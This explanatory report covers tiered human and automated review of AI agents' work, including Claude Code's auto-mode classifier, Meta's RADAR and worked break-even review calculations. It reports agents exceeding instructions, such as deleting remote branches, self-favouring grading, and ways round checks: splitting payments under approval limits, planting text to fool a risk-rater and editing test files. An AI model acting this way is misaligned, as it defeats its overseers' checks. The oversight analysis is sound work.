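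On AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, this method scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one 86% of the time, averaged over four models, compared with 72% for stated confidence alone. With one of the models, setting aside the least confident 10% of attempts raised the success rate of the rest from 80.5% to 89.2%. At those rates, 1,000 attempts would include 195 failures, and reviewers who read only the 100 set aside would find about 98 of them. This 8.7-point gain in success rate was the largest among the agent tests, and the average gain across all models and tests was 4.8 points.

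The record needs an independent grader. When the model graded its own past work, the system did worse than with no grades, because the model marked its confident mistakes as successes. A separate AI grader that agreed with the correct answers 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit.

Features of the change itself, such as the number of files and lines it alters, are easy to collect. But when Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor of failure on such features, using about 500 programming tasks, it ranked attempts less accurately than stated confidence did for all four models. A firm with a long history of incidents has more data to learn from, and Meta's Diff Risk Score uses such a history to predict which code changes will cause serious failures. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead used features of the agent's whole run, such as how its confidence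 varied from step to step.

### FMEA for AI agents

Most published attempts to apply failure mode and effects analysis to AI are frameworks or examples. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) works through a case in which training rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers. It rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as low but nonzero, and concludes that the failure justifies significant investment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists failure modes with their causes, warning signs and controls, including failures of planning and of communication between agents. *The ML FMEA in Action* adapts the severity, occurrence and detection scales to machine learning and applies them to self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots.

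*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent system processed invented audit documents in 220 runs, with one planted error in each of 100 runs. Automated monitors reported anything unusual, and each report received a severity level adapted from a military safety standard. Critical reports went to people, and marginal ones went to automated tracking. This cut the number of reports people had to read from 10,453 to 243.

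The reduction provides little evidence about whether people would have read the right reports. Of the 243 reports, 220 arose because the simulation counted hidden files as missing documents. The monitors produced the same pattern of reports whether or not a run contained a planted error. Severity alone determined where a report went, because the test provided no data on probability or exposure.

Another 10,057 reports came from a single fault, which made the system read every document as if it were an invoice. Each report was marginal on its own, but the fault behind them helped hide the planted errors. Boston and colleagues reasonably conclude that a team should repair faults like this before monitoring individual mistakes.

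### Guidance on tiers

Amazon Web Services' guideline *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* bases its tiers on an action's impact and reversibility. Under this guideline, agents take low-risk, reversible actions by themselves, notify an operator of medium-risk ones, and wait for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* rates the risk of an agent's action first by the type of operation. Agents can read data freely but need one person's approval for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Signals such as an unusual time of day or a recent anomaly can also affect the rating.

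IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorts requests to its IT help desk by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Requests | Share | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests, status questions | 60% | The agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| Accounting setup, faulty connections between systems | 30% | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
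| Live deployments, security changes, permissions | 10% | The agent does not handle these |

Neither AWS guideline includes test results, and IMDA gives no error rates for Dayos before or after the change. The tiers are sensible starting points, but nobody has shown that they sort outputs correctly.

They also leave out much of the calculation. AWS bases its tiers mostly on consequence, so an agent that gets one payment in 20 wrong needs the same approval as one that gets one in 100,000 wrong. If each payment is $8,000 and each review costs $10, the break-even rule would favour reviewing only the first agent's payments. IMDA covers both likelihood and impact but gives no method for combining them. Dayos's question about whether review is realistic concerns the cost of a check, and being hard to review does not make an action safer.

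Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but revoking a permission doesn't necessarily undo what someone did with it. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, an auditor can revoke that access two weeks later, but by then the person may have copied the files.

### Choosing what to score

All of these methods require deciding what counts as one output. A good starting point is the smallest piece of work that a reviewer could reject separately, but scoring pieces one at a time can miss harm that several of them cause together.

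Harmless steps can add up to a harmful result. An agent might copy customer records into a working folder and later share the folder with a supplier, and each step would look routine by itself. IMDA recommends mapping how untrusted data could move through a system. A team can do the same for confidential data, then score the sharing step by what the folder contains when the agent shares it.

Errors also accumulate over a long task, as small leaks did across the 70 seams of Deming's car boot. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. A reviewer could check that figure before the agent places any orders, or check the final order against the warehouse's own count.

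A large change can also avoid review if it is split into small ones. If payments of $5,000 or more need approval, an agent can pay a $12,000 bill in three instalments of $4,000 without approval. It may do this without intending to avoid the rule, since agents often divide work into small parts. The limit should therefore apply to the total paid to one supplier over, say, 30 days, and a series of small code changes to the same feature should be scored as one change. Standing approvals need a similar limit on the total. AWS recommends restricting each one to a specific command, resource or form of request, but an agent could still make a hundred approved payments of $4,900 within those restrictions.

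When many outputs can share one error, scoring each output separately understates the value of review. Suppose an agent sends 5,000 emails, each email has a 1% chance of containing a wrong price, and each wrong price costs $5. The expected loss is $250. If the errors are independent, reading one email saves 5 cents on average, which is too little to justify the review. But if all the emails take the price from one template, there is a 1% chance that every email is wrong and the firm loses $25,000. The expected loss is still $250, but reading one email before the agent sends any would prevent all of it, so the template is the output to score.

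### Who assigns the score

A model is poorly suited to rate the risk of its own work, because the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also make the mistake look harmless. An agent that mistakes a production database for a test one will rate deleting a table as safe.

Some models may also favour their own work. In a small comparison by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own code and 51% for Gemini's. GPT's code did succeed more often overall, which explains some of the gap, and Gemini also rated GPT's code above its own.

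Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. When three models predicted in advance whether an attempt would succeed, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A firm that treated this agreement as independent confirmation would usually have been wrong.

AWS advises against relying on a language model to rate risk if it has read the same untrusted material as the agent, because an attacker could plant text that makes it rate a request as low-risk. It recommends that fixed rules decide the tier, with a model's rating as an optional input that the rules check. The rules can use facts that don't depend on the agent's description of its work, such as the tool it called, the amount of money and the recipient. A firm could still let a model move an output to a stricter tier, where a mistake only causes an unnecessary review, but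 not to a lighter one.

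## Tiered review of AI agents' work in practice

Anthropic uses fixed rules and a model's judgement to review the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent works on a programmer's own files and can run commands, so a mistake may delete work or publish private data. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command and file change. In *auto mode*, which Anthropic made the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, an automated reviewer handles most of these requests instead.

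### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers.

| Kind of action | Example | Check before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot change anything | Searching files | None |
| Edits a file inside the project | Rewriting a function | None, since the user can review the edit in the project's version history |
| Anything else | Running a command, fetching a web page, changing files elsewhere | An AI classifier |

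Users can also write rules that let particular commands through. Auto mode keeps narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, but sets aside any rule it recognises as broad enough to let the agent run any code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier is a separate model that blocks actions if they are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Its default rules cover actions such as deleting stored data in bulk, sending internal data to outsiders, switching off logs and releasing code to live systems. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

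Auto mode also has to judge whether the user authorised the action. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode would block the deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible.

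When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

The classifier works in two stages, starting with a fast filter instructed to block when in doubt. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons about whatever the filter stopped, and it cut these false alarms to 0.4%. But it also released some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

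The value of the second stage depends on how much harm a missed dangerous action would do. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous and a false alarm costs $1 in computing and delay. Removing the second stage would add about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions and catch about 0.1 more dangerous ones. Removing it would therefore be worthwhile only if a dangerous action cost more than about $7,800. A programmer experimenting on a spare copy of code should keep the second stage, while a firm whose agent can reach the customer database might use the filter alone for commands that touch it.

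### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

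| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

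Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The fall is consistent with the low-prevalence effect, since nearly every earlier prompt had been harmless, but tiredness could also explain it. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

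People seem to think harder about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Some of this gap exists simply because a plan contains more to disagree with and most commands are safe. Still, a reviewer with five minutes will probably do more good by reading the plan than by approving another fifty commands.

The experiment has several limits. Anthropic sells the product and published the study when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than an engineer looking after a live database. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch. It caught 89% of them, compared with 83% of the 52 real cases earlier, though Anthropic had changed it in between. The experiment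 measured only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, but the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4% makes this less of a concern.

These limits are unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points. For many users, the alternative to auto mode was to switch off permission checks rather than review carefully. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

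Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Another model graded the harm in each, with a score of 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so more false flags in auto mode would lower its percentage without any reduction in harm.

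Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its testers caught little, but they saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. An engineer who receives two production commands a day, and expects to read them properly, has a much better chance of catching a dangerous one. The classifier can also run on those commands first, with the engineer's review as an additional check.

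OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement. It takes most of its actions in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands but cannot freely access anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. After the seven refusals, the first agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

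Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. These counts show how much human attention the system saves, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Most of the saving comes from the sandbox, which limits the consequence of an error whatever the agent's defect rate. Anthropic's tool-call study found that only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, which suggests that many other agents could work largely inside a sandbox.

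### Meta's RADAR

Sandboxes help less with code that will eventually run on a company's live systems. Meta published the fullest account of tiered review for such code in May 2026. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, where *diff* is Meta's word for a proposed code change), approves some changes without a person and sends the rest to human reviewers.

It first sorts changes by who or what wrote them, as Nagappan describes.

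| Source | Requirement for the source | Usual risk limit | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always makes the same kind of edit | People have approved the script | None | No |
| Script that uses an AI model | People have approved its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| AI agent following a *runbook*, a standard set of instructions for one kind of task | A clean 60-day record | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes |
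| Human engineer | Suitable role and experience, and a place on an on-call rota | Safest 5% | Yes |

The first row applies the idea of scoring the template instead of each copy. This doesn't work for a script that uses a model, because the model's output can differ from file to file.

The next step is a list of exclusions. Open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law and code that requires extra reviews always go to a person. So do changes that a reviewer has already rejected. For changes by human engineers, there are also lists of forbidden phrases and file types.

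The next step is the *Diff Risk Score*, a machine learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. RADAR uses each change's rank rather than the estimate itself, so a limit of 20% admits only the fifth of changes with the lowest scores. The limits in the table are defaults that each part of the company can change. One division has in effect switched the score off for changes by bots and relies on the AI review instead.

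The score measures probability, so the process accounts for consequence mainly through its list of exclusions. This is reasonable as long as somebody keeps the list up to date. A new payment system that nobody had added could get through on a low score.

An AI reviewer then reads the code and sorts everything in it into categories. Removing unused code, adding tests and correcting comments count as safe. Bugs, slow code, security weaknesses and major restructuring count as risks. The reviewer approves a change only if every part of it is safe and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Automated tests must also give acceptable results. Like any stated confidence, the cut-off of 8 needs checking against actual outcomes.

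A bot's change that passes the checks joins the shared code after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human engineer whose change passes can release it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the engineer's change also meets stricter criteria, it needs no review. Any change that fails a check waits for a person to review it, as it would have before RADAR.

### Track records and daily caps

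To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days, and people must have rejected or reversed few of its changes in that time. It must also have landed (merged into the shared code) some minimum number of changes, since a runbook that has hardly run will have a clean record by default. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive code.

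Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. By the rule of three, 60 days without an incident at 2,000 changes a day implies that fewer than about one in 40,000 changes causes one. At 10 changes a day, it implies only that the rate is below one in 200. If a fault suddenly spoiled every change, a runbook would put 10 bad changes a day into the code under the lowest cap and 2,000 under the highest, so the most trusted runbooks can also do the most damage before someone stops them.

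None of the published criteria resets a runbook's record when Meta replaces the model behind it. A new model could therefore start with 60 clean days recorded under the previous model. Each change would still go through the risk score and the AI review, but the high cap would also remain in place.

### What RADAR's low failure rates show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them. Developers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and production incidents followed them at a fiftieth of the rate.

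RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to fail in the first place, so those ratios don't prove that it reviews code better than people do. Nagappan illustrates the risk score with a case where flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 20 changes in 10,000 would cause an incident, 12 of them are among the 1,000 flagged changes and eight are among the other 9,000. Without any review, the flagged changes would cause incidents more than 13 times as often as the rest.

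A slightly better ranking would be enough to produce a ratio of one to fifty. If the safest half of all changes contained 2% of the incident-causing changes, its incident rate would be one forty-ninth of the other half's. RADAR also excludes several kinds of sensitive code, which probably widens the gap. Selection could therefore account for the whole difference, even if the AI reviewer caught no bugs.

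The rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because they are shares of all the changes it reviewed, and it landed only 62% of those. If the other 38% never entered the codebase, they could not have caused incidents, and RADAR's incident rate per landed change would be about one thirty-first of the rate elsewhere, not one fiftieth.

A firm deciding whether to copy RADAR needs to know how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented had they reviewed the same changes. Nagappan reports in a footnote that experts examined all the incidents and that none "were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means that a person would have missed them as well. If so, it is the most relevant safety evidence in the paper, but the experts already knew what had gone wrong when they made that judgement. A better test would be to send a random few per cent of RADAR's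 approvals to human reviewers, without telling them that RADAR had approved the changes, and count the defects they find.

Meta also relaxed the risk score limit during the rollout, from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Nagappan reports that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes and that safety did not suffer. But the paper gives no approval rate from before the change, and its safety figures combine all 535,290 reviews, so they could look excellent even if incidents had doubled after Meta relaxed the limit.

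According to the paper, RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human review. That can't be literally true, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes take 3.3 times as long, which is a reduction of about 70%, or that they take 330% longer, which is a reduction of about 77%. The paper also reports a 35% fall in the median time that changes spend waiting for review and under review. Simple changes tend to be quicker to review whoever reviews them, so part of these savings may also come from selection.

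None of this means that RADAR is unsafe. The absolute number of incidents among its changes must be small, and more than 300,000 changes landed without waiting in the ordinary review queue. The results are good evidence that Meta can identify a large group of changes that seldom cause trouble. They provide little evidence on the other aim of tiered review, which is for reviewers to use the time they save to catch more defects in risky code.

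### Code review on the Claude Code team

Anthropic quickly changed its position on human approval of code changes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced the company's AI code reviewer in March 2026, promised that the reviewer would not approve changes because "that's still a human call". With the reviewer, the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. By October, the Claude Code team was merging some changes that no other person had approved, and in November the company began testing a product that can approve customers' pull requests under a policy file, as KBY Technologies' *Claude Ship* reports.

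According to Wang, the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and without more reversals or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. If reversals or incidents increase, the team concludes that it has only moved the work from reviewing code to repairing it.

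Claude writes about 90% of the code. It runs the tests on its own work, and a second agent reads the change without seeing the first one's reasoning. Once the pull request is open, several agents search it for bugs, others vote on whether each bug is real, and a separate review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a software developer's critique, lists what still needs a person. Billing code, the program that updates customers' copies and the files that control automated tests always do, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The first two are easy to understand, since they can take customers' money or send a fault to every user. The third protects the other checks. An agent that could alter the tests without anyone looking could make any change pass.

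From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reversed 5% of them, or 50. If it merged 2,000 in September and reversed 3%, that would be 60 reversals. Each change would be less likely to fail, but the team would have 10 more failures to fix.

This result is encouraging for a team that was cutting human review, because worse code should have raised the share of pull requests that were reversed. It doesn't show that the new process caused the improvement. Anthropic's models also improved during the year, and if agents split the same work into smaller pull requests, a smaller share of them would need reversing. The overall figure also doesn't separate the changes that no person approved from the others, so we can't tell from it whether they did as well.

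Automated review can waste effort too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that the reviewer spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change. The team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. At the prices Anthropic quoted to customers in March, about $15 to $25 a review, fifty separate reviews would cost around $1,000. If 1% of a team's changes are faulty and the reviewer catches 80% of faults, a single $20 review pays for itself only if the average fault costs at least $2,500. The product already tiers its reviews by checking trivial changes more lightly.

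### Reviewers with the same blind spots

paddo's main objection is that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, five copies of it may all vote that the code is fine.

Paddo's records contain some evidence for this. When paddo gave models real changes to make and ran each model several times, the same model often failed in the same place. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. During five weeks of normal work, paddo also had a model from another company review changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of 51 such reviews, 45 found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. One bug made the software count a refund twice after a payment service timed out.

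The numbers are rough. The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, and 12 of those reviews were of one large change. Some bugs were new, because the author had edited the code between the two reviews. There was also no comparison group, and a second review by Claude would presumably have found some of the bugs too. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, so someone or something has to separate them from the real bugs. But a second model costs little compared with a double refund, and a firm could test the idea by giving both reviewers code with the same planted bugs.

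The Claude Code team measures its reviewer by turning every past incident into a test case. It adopts a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the change raises its score on these tests. This gives the team something like a catch rate, which most firms lack. But the score covers only the kinds of mistake that have already caused an incident, and a reviewer tuned to them may do no better on new kinds.

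### PyTorch, OpenAI and smaller firms

RADAR excludes open-source code, so the developers of PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, planned their own version. It arrived in November 2026 as GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes it as an AI reviewer that can approve pull requests from the project's maintainers.

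PyTorch (2026) had explained the reasoning in May. Only maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files would be eligible for automatic approval, and the standard for accepting code would stay the same. The project also expects authors to read every line that an AI writes for them, and at that time it did not accept unreviewed AI code into its main repository. Under those rules, the author still reads an automatically approved change, but a second person no longer has to. Changes from outsiders still need a maintainer's approval. This is a much smaller step than letting a bot's change land when nobody has read it, as RADAR does. PyTorch justified the step by saying that RADAR's approvals had been good inside Meta, but it gave no figures.

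OpenAI has used AI review to block changes as well as approve them. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) reported this in September, and InfoQ's article on GreenLight lists OpenAI among companies that automate approval but keep human reviewers for risky changes. Since a mistaken block does much less harm than a mistaken approval, a cautious firm could let an AI reviewer only block changes for a few months, count how often it was right and how many defects it missed, and then decide whether to let it approve any.

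At Customer.io, a smaller software company, the evidence that AI approval saves time is much stronger than the evidence that it is safe. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the company had no production incidents in its first 500 AI-approved changes, and that the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. By the rule of three, 500 changes without an incident show that the incident rate is probably below 0.6%. But if one ordinary change in 1,000 caused an incident, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in 500, even without a good reviewer.

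Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* defends merging some changes without human review on the grounds that the old process was weak. At the web-hosting company, people had approved over half of pull requests without comment and had rubber-stamped 18% in less than five minutes. The lack of comments suggests that many changes gained little from waiting for a person, though it doesn't prove that the reviews were useless, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to say about a correct change.

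Wang and Nagappan both point out that a reviewer who finds no bugs may still learn how the code works. Nagappan thinks losing this learning is acceptable at Meta for now, because the changes RADAR handles differ from the ones people usually review, but he expects that to become less certain as RADAR takes on more. A team that stops reading routine changes may find it harder to judge unusual ones, or to repair the system when something breaks at night.

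GitHub made automatic approval available to far more teams in September 2026, when it announced that its AI reviewer, Copilot, could approve changes (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can turn it on separately for each repository. A firm that keeps its documentation and its payment system in different repositories can therefore use a simple form of tiering.

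### Tiers based on who wrote the change

GreenLight gives lighter review to trusted authors. In March 2026, after outages at Amazon, journalists reported an opposite rule that would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing it, so the episode doesn't show how such a rule works, but the idea is a natural reaction to an outage and worth examining.

The rule would make sense if AI-assisted changes failed much more often than others, but an outage involving AI doesn't show that they do. If programmers use AI for 80% of their changes, about 80% of the outages that changes cause will involve AI even if AI doesn't affect the failure rate. To find out whether it does, a firm would have to compare the failure rates of similar changes made with and without AI.

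Even if AI-assisted changes did fail more often, the rule would ignore how much damage a failure would do. A senior engineer would have to approve an AI-assisted correction to a help page, while a hand-written change to the checkout could go ahead under the ordinary rules. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 AI-assisted changes a day and each approval takes ten minutes. The approvals would take 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 senior engineers. By the end of the day, they would probably be approving changes as carelessly as Anthropic's testers did. If only 50 changes a day affect payments, customer data or logins, the same engineers could spend half an hour on each of those, whoever wrote it, for a total of 25 hours.

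A rule based on AI assistance is also hard to enforce. Nagappan points out that engineers already use AI in changes that count as human-written. An engineer in a hurry could avoid the extra approval by not mentioning the AI. Hiding a change to the billing code is much harder, because a program can check which files the change modifies.

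## A worked division of agent outputs into full review, sampling and none

A program that can tell which files a change modifies can also sort a day's work by type. To choose a tier for each type, a firm needs to know roughly how many outputs there are, how often they are faulty, what a fault costs and how long a review takes. The figures below are invented and describe one day at a firm whose agents produce 1,000 outputs.

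| Output | Number | Defect rate | Loss per defect | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 10 | 4% | $50,000 | 30 |
| Large payments | 40 | 3% | $2,000 | 10 |
| Customer emails | 250 | 5% | $100 | 4 |
| Tested code clean-ups | 200 | 6% | $250 | 12 |
| Internal notes | 500 | 8% | $5 | 3 |

The clean-ups tidy existing code and have already passed automated tests. Reviewers cost $1.50 a minute and catch 70% of defects in every type of output.

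### Applying the break-even rule

Reviewing a database change costs $45. If the change is faulty, the review prevents an average of $35,000 of loss, which is 70% of $50,000. The break-even defect rate is therefore 45/35,000, or 0.13%, and the actual rate of 4% is about thirty times higher. The same calculation for each type gives these tiers:

| Output | Cost per review | Saving per review | Break-even rate | Actual rate | Tier |
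|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes | $45 | $1,400 | 0.13% | 4% | Full review |
| Large payments | $15 | $42 | 1.1% | 3% | Full review |
| Customer emails | $6 | $3.50 | 8.6% | 5% | Sample |
| Code clean-ups | $18 | $10.50 | 10.3% | 6% | Sample |
| Internal notes | $4.50 | $0.28 | 129% | 8% | None |

A break-even rate above 100% means that reviewing the notes would lose money even if every note were wrong. The notes have the highest defect rate of the five types, so a firm that prioritized review by defect rate would start with them.

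Only the first two types are worth reviewing in full. The next table compares that plan with two uniform ones.

| Plan | Minutes | Review cost | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all database changes and large payments | 700 | $1,050 | $15,680 | $14,630 |
| Spread 700 minutes evenly over all work | 700 | $1,050 | $2,350 | $1,300 |
| Review everything | 5,600 | $8,400 | $18,795 | $10,395 |

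Reviewing everything would take twelve people instead of two. The extra 4,900 minutes would cost $7,350 and prevent only $3,115 of loss.

A manager who judged reviewers by the number of defects they found would wrongly choose the even spread. Reviewers find nearly six defects a day under that plan, most of them in internal notes, and about one under the targeted plan.

The targeted plan still leaves $11,170 of expected loss a day, more than half of it from faulty database changes that the reviewer passed. A second review of each database change would cost another $45 and save $420 if the second reviewer caught 70% of what the first had missed. Even if the second reviewer caught only 20%, the review would save $120 and still be a better use of time than reading emails.

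### Sampling the emails and clean-ups

Each email review costs $2.50 more than it saves, so the only reason to sample emails is to learn how the agent is performing. Full review would pay for itself only if the defect rate rose from 5% to 8.6% for emails, and from 6% to 10.3% for clean-up. A new model or a badly edited prompt could easily cause an increase that large.

Suppose reviewers read 25 emails and 10 clean-ups a day, chosen at random. With the database changes and payments, this takes 920 minutes, which two people can do in an eight-hour day.

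If the email defect rate rises to 12%, reviewers will find an average of 2.1 faulty emails a day instead of 0.9. One day's results are too noisy to show the rise, because reviewers will find two or more faulty emails on about one ordinary day in five. The table gives three possible rules for raising an alarm.

| Period | Alarm if reviewers find at least | Chance of a false alarm at 5% | Chance of an alarm at 12% |
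|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 defects | 6% | 35% |
| 5 days | 8 defects | 7% | 83% |
| 10 days | 15 defects | 3% | 94% |

The firm would therefore usually detect the rise within a working week, and almost always within two. After an alarm, it can switch to full review of emails until the results improve.

The sample is poor value if mild drift is the only danger. Reading 25 emails a day costs $62.50 more than it saves, or about $15,600 over 250 working days. At a 12% defect rate, reviewing the other 225 emails would gain $540 a day, so the sample would have to catch drift on about 29 days a year to pay for itself. But a fault that spoiled half of the emails would add $11,250 to the daily loss. The sample would almost certainly show a fault that large on the first day, and stopping it two days sooner would cover the sample's cost for the year. A firm whose customers complain within hours needs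 the sample less.

### Estimating the overall defect rate

The firm may also want to know how often its agents make mistakes overall. Reviewers read every payment but only one email in ten, so dividing the defects found by the outputs reviewed would give a misleading rate. The firm has to weight each defect by the inverse of its chance of selection, which means counting each faulty email found as ten.

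The table shows a possible month of 20 working days. Reviewers also read 100 randomly chosen notes, purely for measurement.

| Output | Produced | Reviewed | Defects found | Weight | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 200 | 200 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Large payments | 800 | 800 | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| Customer emails | 5,000 | 500 | 18 | 10 | 180 |
| Code clean-ups | 4,000 | 200 | 8 | 20 | 160 |
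| Internal notes | 10,000 | 100 | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,800 | 55 | | 963 |

The unweighted rate is 55/1,800, or 3.1%. The weighted rate is 963/20,000, or 4.8%, and dividing by the 70% catch rate gives 6.9%. The true rate in the example is 6.6%, more than twice the unweighted rate.

The weighted estimate is still rough, because six faulty notes account for 600 of the 963 defects. If reviewers had happened to find three faulty notes, the estimate would have been 4.7%, and with ten it would have been 9.7%. This uncertainty hardly affects the estimated loss, since errors in notes make up less than 1% of it.

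The method works only if the firm knows each output's chance of selection. Many teams review whatever looks important, which tianpan.co calls "a mood" rather than a policy, so they can't work out the weights. The firm also can't estimate anything about a type of output that nobody samples.

Prove AI, a software vendor, warns against relying on a single figure for the share of outputs reviewed. In this example, the overall share is 9%, but the share for each type of output ranges from 100% for payments to 1% for notes.

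### If the estimates are wrong

The loss per defect is usually the hardest figure to estimate. Turning the rule around gives the loss above which review pays.

| Output | Estimated loss per defect | Loss above which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Database changes | $50,000 | $1,607 |
| Large payments | $2,000 | $714 |
| Customer emails | $100 | $171 |
| Code clean-ups | $250 | $429 |
| Internal notes | $5 | $80 |

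The database changes and the notes stay in their tiers even if their estimates are wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. An error of that size could move the other three to a different tier, so the firm should spend its time on those estimates.

Underestimating the loss from an error can cost far more than overestimating it. If an email error costs $1,000 but the firm assumes less and reads only its sample, it forgoes $6,525 a day by not reading the other 225 emails. If the firm assumes $1,000 when the loss is $100, it wastes about $560 a day reading those 225.

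An average can also hide a few outputs that deserve full review. Suppose ten of the 250 emails quote contract prices, and an error in one of those costs $2,000. An error in any other email costs about $21, so the average is still $100. Reviewing the ten would cost $60 a day and save $700. If a program can separate the two groups, splitting a type may therefore be worth more than refining the estimate for the whole type.

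#### A lower catch rate

A catch rate of 70% may be too high. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised a coding agent whose work contained planted defects with no obvious symptoms. They fixed 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, when their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. One defect made a program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them, which people could easily miss if they only reran the example they had been given.

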